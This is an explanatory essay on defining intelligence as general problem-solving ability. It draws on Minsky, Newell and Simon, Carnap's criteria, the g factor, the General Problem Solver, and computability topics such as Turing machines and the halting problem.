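# Defining intelligence as general problem-solving ability

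## What does it mean to define intelligence as the ability to solve problems?

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many definitions of intelligence but agreed on none. One family of definitions holds that a person, animal or machine is intelligent to the degree that it can solve problems. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, and some from each group mention problem solving. Perhaps the most compact wording is "the ability to solve hard problems", from *The Society of Mind* (1985) by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

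Minsky offered the phrase as what people usually mean by "intelligence", not as his own definition. It comes from a one-page dialogue with an imaginary critic, which Smaill's *Fundamentals of AI*, a tutorial sheet for students, contains in full. Minsky tells the critic that an author should use words the way other people use them. The critic asks what "hard" means, and whether corals are intelligent, since humans needed a lot of intelligence to build the pyramids and coral animals build larger structures. Minsky answers that such animals never work anything out, but run procedures that evolution built into them. When the critic replies that evolution must then be intelligent, Minsky disagrees, because people also use the word for swiftness and efficiency, and evolution is very slow. His answers add the conditions that the solver must find the solution itself and do so reasonably fast. Minsky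 ends by proposing instead that "intelligence" is our name for whichever problem-solving processes we do not yet understand, and he accepts that its meaning will shift as psychology advances.

McCarthy (2007), another founder of the field, wrote of goals instead of problems. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, he defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" presumably excludes strength, money and luck, which also help people achieve goals. He answered "Not yet" to the question of whether there is a solid definition that does not depend on human intelligence, because researchers could not say in general which computational procedures they wanted to call intelligent.

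In *Frames of Mind* (1983), the psychologist Howard Gardner argued that people have several separate intelligences. His introduction to the 1993 edition defines an intelligence as the ability "to solve problems, or to create products" that at least one culture values, and he gave nearly the same definition in ASCD's *The First Seven. . . and the Eighth*, an interview for educators. Gardner noted that this definition doesn't cover where the abilities come from or how to test them.

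### Problems, instances and classes

The usual analysis of the word "problem" comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first problem-solving programs in the 1950s and compared them with people working on the same tasks. The course notes *Problem Solving* summarise their 1972 account, in which solving a problem means searching a space of states. The space has an initial state, a goal state and operators, which are the permitted moves from one state to another. A test that recognises the goal can replace a full description of it.

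In a maze on squared paper with a flag somewhere inside, the state is the square where the walker stands, and the initial state is the entrance. The operators are single steps north, south, east or west where no wall blocks the way. The test is whether the walker has reached the flag, and a solution is any list of steps that leads there. Less spatial problems, such as logical proofs, can be described the same way. In a proof, the axioms are the initial state, the rules of inference are the operators, and the test is whether the last line is the theorem. Gardner's later chapter *In a Nutshell* similarly describes a problem-solving skill as one that allows a person to find "the appropriate route" to a goal.

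The same maze can pose different problems to different solvers. Simon and Newell's article *Human Problem Solving*, based on the last chapter of their book of the same name, distinguishes the task environment, which is the task as an outside observer describes it, from the problem space, which is the task as the solver represents it. Someone with a plan of the maze can see at a glance which corridors are dead ends, while someone inside it can see only a few metres of path.

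A single maze is a problem instance, and all ten-by-ten mazes with an entrance and a flag form a problem class. A machine can solve an instance with only the right list of steps, but that list may fail if one wall moves. To solve the class, it needs a method that produces a correct list for every maze in it. For example, a solver with a map of the maze can write 0 on the entrance, 1 on every square one step away from it, 2 on every blank square one step away from a 1, and so on until it numbers the flag's square. It then traces the numbers back down to 0 and reverses that path. This method finds a shortest route through any finite maze that has a route.

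Storing more lists of answers cannot replace a method for solving mazes. A ten-by-ten grid has 180 places between neighbouring squares where a wall may or may not stand, so there are 2^180 possible layouts (roughly 1.5 × 10^54), far too many to store an answer for each. If a machine does well on mazes that its builder drew at random and never showed it, it is far more likely to be using a fairly general method than stored answers. Legg and Hutter's *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) ties intelligence to a class of problems rather than a single problem for a similar reason. It treats intelligence as the ability to cope with a range of possibilities that nobody can wholly anticipate, as opposed to "one fixed and known environment".

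A solver can often succeed on a class of problems even when no method solves every instance. McCarthy's example is whether a polynomial equation in several variables has whole-number solutions. Many people can see that x² + y² = 25 has one (x = 3, y = 4), but no algorithm can settle every equation of this kind, and McCarthy points out that people cannot guarantee to do so either. So "able to solve problems of this class" may mean guaranteed to solve every instance, or frequently successful on the instances that come up.

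### Dictionary definitions, working definitions and Carnap's requirements

Whether one of these wordings is a good definition depends on its purpose. Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), distinguishes two kinds of definition. A dictionary definition describes how people already use a word, so a survey of usage can show whether it is accurate. A working definition prescribes a use that a researcher proposes to set a project's objective, and others may or may not adopt it. Minsky's phrase is, by his own account, a dictionary definition. The Self-Aware Systems blog post *What is intelligence* (2011) offers a very similar phrase, "the ability to solve problems using limited resources", as a working definition for a discussion of tasks like proving theorems and designing hardware. Evidence that most people use the word differently would count against Minsky's definition but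 hardly against the blog post's, which fails only if it serves that discussion badly.

Wang compares working definitions using four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew up in 1950, when he needed a definition of probability. Carnap used the term explication for replacing a vague everyday concept (the explicandum) with a more exact one (the explicatum) that is useful in science. Chen (2026) applies the same requirements in *On the universal definition of intelligence* and quotes Carnap's view that it makes no sense to ask whether an explication is right or wrong, only whether it is satisfactory and whether it is more satisfactory than another.

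Similarity requires the new concept to fit most of the cases in which people have used the old one, though considerable differences are allowed. Carnap's example is "fish", which once included whales and seals in everyday speech. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept because it was more useful to them. Chen's example of a definition that fails this requirement is intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but unrelated to intelligence. For Wang, similarity means that a definition of intelligence has to cover an ordinary human being and allow for intelligent animals and machines. It should not cover everything, since most people would not call a sorting program intelligent, and it need not follow the marketing use of "intelligent" for anything better or more powerful.

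A definition is exact when its rules of use are clear enough to connect the concept with others in science, as physicists connected temperature with the motion of molecules. Wang treats intelligence as a matter of degree, so an exact definition has to give some guidance on how to determine the degree. He therefore prefers formal definitions, though he cautions that people must still interpret a formula before they can apply it, and may interpret it differently. Chen is wary of definitions that rely heavily on words such as "broad", "deep" and "complex", and Minsky's "hard" looks like another such word, as his critic noticed.

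Carnap considered a concept fruitful if it helps people formulate general laws, or theorems if the concept is a logical one. Wang also wants a definition of intelligence to help people building AI systems decide which features of the human mind to reproduce and which to ignore. Chen cautions that only later science can show whether a concept was fruitful. Simplicity is the least contentious requirement, and Wang values it because a simpler concept is easier to use.

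The four criteria can conflict. For example, adding clauses to a definition may make it more exact, but also makes it less simple. Wang concludes that each researcher has to compromise and decide how much weight to give each criterion. His own definition, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", is not one of the problem-solving definitions.

### Five things the wording leaves open

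Comparing the intelligence of two solvers by their "ability to solve problems" first requires specifying five things: which problems count, how they are weighted, what counts as success, what resources the solvers may use, and what preparation they may have.

The problem class is the set of problems that someone claims the ability covers. It might be all mazes, all mazes on small grids, or everything a person meets in a lifetime. Gardner restricts the class by requiring that a culture value the ability. This excludes the recall of nonsense syllables, a favourite task of experimental psychologists, because he thinks the experimenters contrived it and no culture values it.

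The weighting is the rule for how much each problem in a class contributes to the overall judgement. A solver that manages a thousand tiny mazes and no large one scores well if every maze counts the same. Minsky's "hard" works as a rough weighting that gives easy problems little or no weight, though he supplied no scale of hardness. Legg and Hutter later specified the weighting with a mathematical formula.

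The success criterion defines what counts as solving a problem. For the maze, it could be reaching the flag at all, reaching it by the shortest possible route, or getting close to it. Legg and Hutter's collection includes a definition by the AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum that requires only an "adequate solution". Self-Aware Systems uses the criterion to include vaguer tasks. Telling a funny story, for example, becomes a problem once somebody specifies the effect, such as making Fred laugh.

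The resource budget covers the time, memory, energy, attempts and tools that a solver may use. The inventor Ray Kurzweil included it in his definition of intelligence, "the ability to use optimally limited resources including time to achieve goals". Self-Aware Systems explains that a limit is needed because many tasks that seem to call for intelligence become easy with unlimited computation. Simon and Newell's Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that proved theorems in symbolic logic, used rules of thumb to pick promising steps, and for its more difficult proofs it typically searched about 50 branches. If a machine had looked for the same proofs by checking every possibility, the number of cases to examine would have been hundreds or thousands of digits long. With no limit on resources, both methods find the proof, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either.

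Preparation is the built-in knowledge and earlier experience that a solver brings to a problem. The psychologist Walter Bingham alluded to it in 1937 when he wrote of the ability "to solve new problems", since a problem is new only relative to what the solver has met before. Minsky's remark about birds also concerns preparation, as does François Chollet's definition of intelligence, which measures new skill against built-in knowledge and experience.

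These choices can decide a comparison between, for example, two maze-walking machines called Follower and Mapper. Follower has no memory and walks with its right hand on the wall. If the corridors never form a loop, this route covers all of them, so Follower will reach the flag. If they do form loops, it may return to the entrance without having passed the flag. Mapper records each square it visits and the openings around it, then heads for the nearest square it has not tried. It can handle loops, but its memory holds only 400 squares.

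Both machines face ten mazes. Six are large, with 2,500 squares each and no loops, and their flags are so deep inside that Mapper fills its notebook before reaching them. The other four have only 100 squares each, but their loops make Follower miss the flag. At first, each maze is worth one point, which a machine earns by reaching the flag. Each later row of the table changes only one item.

| Terms of the comparison | Follower | Mapper | Why |
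|---|---|---|---|
| Starting terms | 6 | 4 | Follower solves the large mazes, Mapper the small ones |
| Problem class: only mazes of up to 400 squares | 0 | 4 | The six large mazes drop out |
| Weighting: a maze with loops counts double | 6 | 8 | Mapper's four mazes are now worth two points each |
| Success criterion: after exploring freely, walk a shortest route | 0 | 4 | Follower goes down the same dead ends again; Mapper works out a route from its notes |
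| Resource budget: a notebook for 2,500 squares | 6 | 10 | Mapper can now finish the large mazes |
| Preparation: no credit for a method the builder designed for that kind of maze | 0 | 4 | Follower's builder chose the right-hand rule for mazes without loops; Mapper's builder had no mazes in mind |

Under the starting terms, Follower is the more intelligent machine, but any one of the five changes puts Mapper ahead. Only the larger notebook changes what either machine can do. The other four reverse the ranking by changing the method of counting, while both machines behave exactly as before.

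Carnap saw scholars attacking one another's definitions of probability and concluded, as Chen recounts, that they were trying to define two different things: how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, and how often an event occurs in the long run. Two people who disagree about Follower and Mapper could likewise accept all the facts about the machines and the same short definition of intelligence, but have different rows of the table in mind.

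## Why do so many people adopt this definition?

Despite these gaps, psychologists, animal researchers, educators and computer scientists all use some version of the definition. One attraction is that, as Wang points out, people already judge one another's intelligence by how well they solve problems. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, report that expert definitions generally agree with laypeople's views. In the 1990s, 52 professors who studied intelligence signed a statement that listed problem solving as a component of intelligence, alongside reasoning, planning and learning quickly. Gignac and Szodorai criticise that statement for listing examples of intelligence without saying what they have in common.

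The definition is also easy to apply, because an experimenter can give a problem to a bird, a child or a program and record whether it finds the solution without knowing how its brain or code works. The experimenter doesn't need a theory of consciousness either, since they can see whether a machine reaches the flag in a maze whether or not the machine experiences anything. In a 1988 passage that Wang quotes, McCarthy wrote that methods of achieving goals are similar whether the solver is "human, a Martian, or a computer program".

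Some rival definitions lack this neutrality. If intelligence means working as the human brain does, a machine with a different design cannot have it, however much it achieves. Wang compares this to confusing the goal of flying with the goal of flying like a bird. If intelligence means behaving like a human, an intelligent extraterrestrial would probably fail. Alan Turing claimed only that passing his imitation game was sufficient for thinking, not necessary, though many people take the game for such a definition. The psychologist Edwin Boring proposed that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure, which leaves out infants and anyone else who cannot take the tests.

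### Chen's verdict: simple but inexact

Chen judges six definitions of intelligence by Carnap's four requirements. One is the ability to solve complex problems, which he finds "perfectly satisfies" the requirement of simplicity because almost everyone understands it at once. An IQ score, by contrast, depends on a set of subtests, a weight for each and a comparison with other test takers. Chen also suggests that the definition appeals to people because creatures that solve problems well are more likely to survive.

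In his view, the definition's "most significant flaw" is that the word "complex" makes it inexact. The definition seems to need some such word, because mice run mazes very quickly and certain slime moulds can find the shortest path through one, but nobody would call them more intelligent than humans even if they solved mazes faster. However, researchers have no agreed scale of complexity. A task that is difficult for one person may be easy for another, and difficulty varies even more between a person and a machine.

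Chen's verdicts on the other two requirements are mixed. On similarity, the definition fits how AI researchers measure progress, which is by scores on sets of test problems. In humans, a meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.43 between complex problem solving and intelligence. As a counterexample, he imagines a person inside a robot with superhuman strength and precision. Together they solve more problems than the person could alone, but the person is no more intelligent. Fixing the resource budget seems to meet this objection fairly easily, since the robot is a tool and a fair comparison would give it to both solvers or to neither.

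On fruitfulness, Chen worries that testing will become harder as solvers improve, because testers will have to set problems whose answers they don't know. This is a real difficulty for open-ended problems such as running a business well, but it matters less for mazes and proofs, where testers can often check an answer they couldn't have found themselves.

### Is there a general ability in humans?

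Calling someone a good general problem solver assumes that success at one kind of problem goes with success at others. The best evidence for this comes from mental tests. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the rest. Later researchers found the same pattern with tests of vocabulary, spatial reasoning, memory and arithmetic. Gignac and Szodorai put the average correlation between different abilities at about 0.45 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They add that laypeople tend to underestimate how closely the abilities are related.

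Spearman explained the pattern with a general factor, which psychologists call *g*. In the simplest version of his model, a person's score on a test is the sum of two parts:

score = (loading × *g*) + a part specific to that test

A test's loading measures how strongly it depends on *g*. If scores and *g* have the same spread, and every test has the same loading, the correlation between any two tests is the loading squared. The loading squared is also the share of the variance in each test (the differences between people's scores) that *g* accounts for. So average correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 imply that *g* accounts for roughly 45 to 50% of the variance, with loadings of about 0.7. Real tests have unequal loadings, so the share depends on which tests the researcher chooses, but 40 to 50% is typical of a broad set. The remaining half or so comes from measurement error and from factors specific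 to particular tests or narrower groups of them, which is why a person can be good with words and poor with maps.

Psychologists disagree about whether *g* is a cause of the correlations or only a summary of them. Spearman thought it might be a kind of mental energy. The psychologist Mike Anderson argued in the 1990s that verbal and spatial abilities come from separate modules that would be uncorrelated on their own, but that both rely on one basic processing mechanism, which runs faster in some people than in others. Arthur Jensen, who wrote a large study of *g*, thought it "inescapable" that the abilities share some general property of the nervous system, such as the number of neurons or how fast they conduct signals.

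But correlations of this size could also arise without a common cause, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, all equally important, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 abilities, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. A factor analysis of the scores would find a strong *g*, but it would reflect only the overlap between tests.

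Jensen himself said it was a mistake to think of *g* as a psychological process. A psychologist can study a process in a single person, as Hermann Ebbinghaus did in memory experiments on himself alone, but *g* appears only in the differences between people. To look for something similar within individuals, Schmiedek and colleagues gave 101 people nine tests of working memory, processing speed and episodic memory on 100 occasions over six months. After allowing for improvement with practice, they found that a person's scores on different abilities tended to rise and fall together, especially in the two kinds of memory, though less strongly than scores correlate across people. Gignac and Szodorai, who describe the study, think it makes a common basis more plausible, but concede that the sample was small and the tests too alike to measure general intelligence well. A bad night's sleep could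 also lower every score at once, so the result hardly settles whether there is a general ability.

Even as a summary, *g* gives the definition some support, because one test result helps predict how the same person will do on quite different problems. But this doesn't mean that practising one task improves performance on others. After about 250 hours of practice each, two students could recall strings of 68 and 82 digits, compared with about seven for a typical adult, but other researchers found that such training doesn't even improve memory for letters. Correlations among humans, who all have much the same kind of brain, also don't show that abilities go together in other kinds of problem solver. Gignac and Szodorai propose that researchers look separately for a common factor in the scores of AI systems.

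### The General Problem Solver

The definition also gave early AI researchers something to build. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wrote that a theory of problem solving should predict how a solver performs on specified tasks and explain the processes it uses and the mechanisms that carry them out. A working program could meet these demands unusually well, since anyone could run it and compare its steps with a person's. The three began writing such a program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), in 1957, and *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* described it in December 1958. GPS kept its knowledge of each task separate from its problem-solving method, so in principle the same method would work for any task a user could describe to it.

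Its main method was means-ends analysis. The program compares the current state with the goal, picks out the most important difference, and looks for an operator that would reduce it. If the rules do not yet allow that operator, the program sets a subgoal of reaching a state in which they do, and applies the same procedure to the subgoal. It may have to repeat this several times before it finds an operator it can apply immediately.

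The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how this works. It has three pegs, A, B and C. In this short version, a large, a medium and a small disc are stacked on peg A, with the largest at the bottom and the smallest on top. The goal is to move all three to peg C, one at a time, without ever putting a disc on top of a smaller one. A user tells the program that a larger disc's position matters more than a smaller one's.

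All three discs are on the wrong peg, so the most important difference is the position of the large disc. The operator "move large from A to C" would remove this difference, but the medium and small discs are in the way. The program therefore sets a subgoal of moving the medium disc to B. The small disc blocks that move too, so the program sets another subgoal, moving the small disc to C. Nothing blocks this move, so the program makes it first. The table gives the full solution, with each peg's discs listed from bottom to top.

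| Move | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C | Reason for the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | large, medium, small | – | – | |
| 1. Small to C | large, medium | – | small | Frees the medium disc |
| 2. Medium to B | large | medium | small | Frees the large disc |
| 3. Small to B | large | medium, small | – | Clears peg C for the large disc |
| 4. Large to C | – | medium, small | large | Removes the most important difference |
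| 5. Small to A | small | medium | large | Frees the medium disc again |
| 6. Medium to C | small | – | large, medium | Removes the next difference |
| 7. Small to C | – | – | large, medium, small | Reaches the goal |

The third move takes the small disc off the peg where it must end up. A program that accepted only moves that put more discs on peg C would reject this move and get stuck. Means-ends analysis allows it because the large disc's position matters more. The user supplied this ranking of the discs rather than leaving GPS to discover it, so the solution is partly due to how the program was prepared.

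A 1963 version of GPS came with two tasks, symbolic logic and the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle. By the end of the 1960s, Newell and his student George Ernst had tried it on eleven, including the Tower of Hanoi, symbolic integration, analysing the grammar of simple sentences and continuing a series of letters. This was a notable range for one program at the time, but most of the tasks were small puzzles or formal exercises, and GPS could not solve real-world problems.

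GPS stalled partly because larger tasks, like the Logic Theorist's proofs, have far too many possible sequences of steps to check. Means-ends analysis avoids most of them when the differences between the current state and the goal are a good guide to the solution, but when they are a poor guide, too many sequences remain. GPS also depended on people to describe each new task in a form it could use. *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967) examines what that form should be. The description takes a few lines for a puzzle with three pegs, but for a task such as running a shop, choosing the relevant objects, operators and differences may be most of the work.

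GPS eventually led to Soar, a more ambitious attempt to model thinking in general, but most AI research was more piecemeal. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, observed that the field largely proceeds by tackling one task after another, first with crude programs and then with better ones. He thought its history could be written as a geography of the tasks its programs had mastered, such as games, theorem proving and medical diagnosis. The definition encourages this kind of progress because every newly solved problem seems to count as a gain in intelligence, though it leaves open whether the gains add up to anything general.

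### The case for a loose definition

GPS defined problems precisely, but that did not make it general. Some people conclude that researchers should point to general intelligence first and define it later. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a good example. A peregrine falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles deep in the sea, but neither could survive in the other's habitat. Humans have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in machines they designed. Their distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, so evolution cannot have given humans these skills directly, and they had to learn them.

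This contrast between humans and other animals needs explaining whether or not anyone has a formula for it. Wang accepts that many sciences arrived at good definitions of their concepts late, and that the boundaries of physics, chemistry and biology formed gradually. An exact definition that comes too early may pick out something unimportant. Chen recounts Carnap's example of psychologists who defined quantities by describing tests exactly, and expected to find laws connecting the test results with other things. They found none, and eventually dropped the concepts as unfruitful. If they had insisted that the tests captured what they were looking for, their exact definitions would have slowed them down.

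Yet Wang doesn't think researchers can postpone the question of definition for long. People who mean different things by "intelligence" are unlikely to agree on how to build it or which tests would show progress. Even within a single project, some design decisions may follow from one meaning and some from another, and no technical fix will make them compatible. *If Anyone Builds It* also treats the lack of a formal account of generality as a problem, ideally one to solve before people build generally intelligent machines. So a loose definition is good enough to identify what needs explaining, but it can't settle a disagreement about whether a particular machine is intelligent.

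### Wang's dilemma

The disagreement becomes acute when someone asks which problems require intelligence. Wang considers two answers and finds that neither works.

If all problems require intelligence to varying degrees, then a program that sorts a list of names is a little intelligent, and AI is just another word for computing. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford accepted this conclusion in 1995, suggesting that every part of computer science was part of AI. Wang asks why anyone would then need the new concept.

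The other answer is that a problem requires intelligence only if human minds alone can solve it. But then a problem stops qualifying as soon as someone writes a program that solves it, so nobody could ever build an intelligent machine. AI becomes "whatever hasn't been done yet", a phrase Wang takes from Douglas Hofstadter. Researchers call this the AI effect, and chess is the usual example. Many people regarded chess as a test of intelligence until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Afterwards, people commonly said that the machine had merely calculated.

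Not every case of the AI effect is unfair to machines, though. Wang notes that people don't usually regard checking every possibility as intelligent, even when it solves a problem perfectly. And someone who valued chess as a sign of wider ability could reasonably decide it was a worse test than they thought after learning that a machine could play it superbly and do nothing else.

A third approach is to list worthwhile problems. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, for example, proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Wang grants that such problems have practical value but asks why they need intelligence when others do not, which a list does not explain.

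### Does it help to say that generality comes in degrees?

Defenders of the definition can reply that intelligence depends on how wide a range of problems a solver can handle, not on whether it can solve any special kind. *If Anyone Builds It* illustrates this with the chess program Deep Blue and with AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go. Deep Blue could not even play draughts. Variants of AlphaGo's algorithms were more general because they learned to play Go, chess and Atari video games, though they still could not fetch milk from a shop. Mice can learn to find their way through a maze, but humans can learn far more things, including much stranger ones.

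This reply makes the dilemma much weaker. The definition can count all problems without equating intelligence with computing, because a sorting program solves only a tiny range of them and so ranks very low. The reply also avoids the AI effect, because chess can stay in the problem class after a machine masters it, and the machine gets credit only for chess.

The range of problems a solver can handle is hard to measure. One solver is clearly more general than another if it can do everything the other can and more. Most pairs of solvers can't be compared this way, including people and Deep Blue, because Deep Blue plays chess better than nearly all humans. To conclude that humans are more general, one has to give more weight to driving, shopping, physics and everything else they can learn than to excellent chess. Hardly anyone would object to that weighting, but the reply doesn't supply it.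 Chen raises the same question about two machines, one superb at a single problem and the other good at many, and finds no answer in the definition.

It is also hard to count problems. Chess and Go might be two problems, or two instances of one problem, winning a board game. Someone could also put a thousand narrow programs in one box, with a switch to select the right one, and the box would handle a wide range of tasks although nothing inside it was general. *If Anyone Builds It* partly answers this by asking how much a system learns rather than how much it knows. It compares Alice, who memorises separate routes through a new town, with Beth, who studies the map and can find her way somewhere new. A box of fixed programs is like Alice, since it fails on the first task its builder left out. However, measuring how much a system can learn still requires choosing things for it to learn, and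 the page offers no way to quantify them.

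## What if the problems are all those a computer could solve?

To measure how wide a range of problems a solver can handle, one could start from the widest range any machine could handle. Computability theory, a branch of mathematics that began in the 1930s, describes that range exactly. A problem is computable if some step-by-step procedure solves every instance of it, however much time and memory the procedure needs. Using this class avoids the need to pick problems by hand, but it also removes every limit on time and memory.

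### Turing machines

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine modelled on a person calculating with pencil and paper. It has an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states, which correspond to what the person is keeping in mind. For each state and symbol, a table of rules specifies either what to write, which way to move the head and which state to enter next, or that the machine should stop.

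A machine that adds 1 to a binary number needs only one state and three rules. It starts at the rightmost digit. If it reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves one square to the left. If it reads a 0, it writes a 1 and stops. If it reads a blank, it also writes a 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it turns the last two 1s into 0s and the 0 before them into a 1, which leaves 1100 (twelve). Machines with more rules can do long division, or find the shortest route through a maze written out as a string of symbols.

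According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that a person could work out by following fixed rules. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, explains that nobody can prove the thesis, because it equates an exact concept with an informal one. Turing himself placed it "between a theorem and a definition". In Carnap's terms, it is an unusually successful explication. Other logicians tried to make the same informal idea exact using functions that refer to themselves, or functions that act on other functions. Casares (2015), in *Syntax Evolution*, recounts how their systems, which look nothing like a Turing machine, turned out to compute exactly the same things.

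Fox also defends a physical version of the thesis, in which no physical device can compute more than a Turing machine. Quantum computers could factor large numbers much faster than ordinary ones, but an ordinary computer can simulate them given enough time. So if the physical version is true, a future AI may be faster than today's computers, but it will never compute anything that they couldn't compute eventually.

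Because a table of rules is finite, a person can write it on a tape as a string of symbols. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which takes another machine's table and input as its own input. The universal machine keeps a record of the other machine's tape and state, looks up the rule that applies, makes the change and repeats. It produces the same output the other machine would have produced. A modern computer is a universal machine except that its memory is limited, and we now call the table on the tape a program.

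### The halting problem

Some programs finish, and others run forever. For example, a program that counts upwards until it reaches a number that is odd and even will never stop. For other programs, it is much harder to tell whether they stop. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved or refuted it. A short program can check these even numbers one by one and stop at the first exception, so anyone who knew whether that program stops would know whether the conjecture is true.

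The halting problem is to find one method that works out, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. No such method exists, by an argument that derives from Turing's 1936 paper:

1. Suppose there is such a method, and call the program that carries it out H. Given the text of any program and an input for it, H always outputs either "stops" or "runs forever", and it is always right.
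2. Use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program as its input. D first runs H to find out what that program would do if its input were its own text.
3. D then does the opposite. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
4. Now give D its own text. If H outputs "stops" for this case, D loops forever, so H is wrong. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops, so H is wrong again.
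5. H has no other output available, so a program that is always right cannot exist.

Any real program that attempts the task must therefore give a wrong answer, or no answer, in at least one case. A programmer could patch it by storing the right answer to that case, but the patched program would have a D of its own. Although no program can answer every case, each single case can be answered by some program, because a given program and input have only two possible answers and one of two very short programs prints the right one, even if nobody knows which.

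The halting problem is one of many uncomputable functions. We can list all possible programs from shortest to longest, but Fox notes that no such list could include every function from strings of symbols to strings of symbols. In this sense, almost all functions are uncomputable. Most have no finite description, so nobody could pose them as problems. The halting problem is more troubling because anyone can state it in a sentence. If intelligence required the ability to solve every well-stated problem, no machine would be intelligent and, if Fox is right about physics, neither would any person.

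### Why a laptop ties with a supercomputer

Restricting the class to computable problems removes this obstacle but creates the opposite one, because every computable problem has a program that solves it and a universal machine can run any program. A cheap laptop with enough memory can therefore solve every computable problem once somebody supplies the right programs, and the largest supercomputer can do no more. The laptop might need a year for what the supercomputer does in a minute, but that difference doesn't count if there is no time limit.

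Even simple systems can be universal. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on, and with the right starting pattern the grid can imitate a universal machine. A patient twelve-year-old with unlimited paper can do so too, since each step of a Turing machine is easy enough to carry out with a pencil. By this measure, the child is as good a problem solver as a laptop or Turing himself.

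The measure separates universal machines from weaker ones, such as Follower, the maze-walker that can only keep its right hand on the wall. But in nearly all the comparisons people care about, between two people, two AI systems or a person and an AI system, both solvers get the maximum score.

### Running a solution and finding one

An obvious objection is that the laptop hasn't solved anything if somebody else wrote the program. In *Problem Theory*, Casares (2014) calls the answer to a problem its solution and the process of reaching it a resolution. He treats the search for a resolution as a further problem, the metaproblem. In a division sum, the solution is a number and the resolution is long division. A laptop can carry out long division, but whoever invented the method solved the metaproblem.

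Yet without a time limit, even finding an answer can be mechanical. If a program can check any proposed answer, as it can with a proof or a route through a maze, another short program can generate every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check each one until something passes. This program will find an answer if there is one. Levin's universal search, a similar method, will too, and more efficiently. An alphabet of 30 symbols gives about 5 × 10^147 strings of 100 characters, so nobody will ever finish searching them all. Still, with no time limit in the definition, a laptop running this program would count as able to find any proof that exists, and so as equal to every mathematician at finding proofs.

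However, no single method can find every solution that a computer could run. Suppose we have a numbered list of all programs and want to know which of the first thousand eventually stop when they start with no input. A table of a thousand entries answers this question, and a laptop can easily store the table and read it out. The same is true for the first million programs, or any other number. But no program can produce the right table for every number, because it would then solve the halting problem. Universality therefore guarantees only that a computer can run a solution once it has been given one.

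### Is a universal machine enough for intelligence?

Some theorists have put universality at the centre of intelligence. In 1976 Newell and Simon proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system combines physical patterns, called symbols, into expressions and has processes that turn those expressions into new ones. In chess, the symbols are the pieces, the expressions are positions on the board, and the processes are the legal moves. Newell and Simon regarded a physical symbol system as a kind of universal machine.

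Newell and Simon used "sufficient" to mean that any large enough symbol system could become intelligent if organised in the right way. On this view the laptop could become intelligent but is not yet. The hypothesis leaves out what the right organisation is. They addressed that separately, proposing that symbol systems solve problems by searching, and that intelligent ones keep the search short.

They used "necessary" to mean that anything intelligent, including a human being, will turn out to be a symbol system. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that experts rely mainly on unconscious intuition, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that moved about well without any high-level symbols. Neural networks, which now dominate AI, work with huge arrays of numbers that often have no identifiable meaning. Whether these cases refute the hypothesis depends on what a symbol is. If symbols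 must have recognisable meanings, the success of neural networks is strong evidence that intelligence doesn't require them. But the computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau pointed out in 1994 that if any digital signal is a symbol, the sufficiency of symbol systems for intelligence follows almost automatically from the universality of computers. The hypothesis then amounts to little more than the claim that a computer could imitate a brain.

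Casares goes further and equates problem solving with computing. In his theory, a problem consists of some freedom, which is the range of possible answers, and a condition that an answer has to meet. For a maze, the freedom is every possible list of steps, and the condition is that the list leads to the flag. His argument for equating the two draws on Turing's 1936 paper on whether a method could decide, for every statement in formal logic, if it is provable. Turing showed that no Turing machine could do this and concluded that the problem was unsolvable. Casares points out that this conclusion follows only if solving a problem means solving it with a Turing machine.

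This is right about Turing's problem, which called for a mechanical method, but it doesn't follow that everything people call problem solving is computing. Casares himself calls a problem "expressible" only if a mechanical procedure can check any proposed answer in finite time, and it is far from clear that comforting a friend or running a country meets that condition.

Casares also uses the identity to explain human evolution. He argues that creatures that solve more problems are more likely to survive, so evolution favoured more computing power until our ancestors reached the maximum, Turing completeness, which is the ability to carry out any computation. In his view, only humans have reached it, since only humans can learn any language, whether English or the programming language Lisp. He adds that people need enough time and external memory to compute everything a Turing machine can,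 but he treats these as separate from computing capacity.

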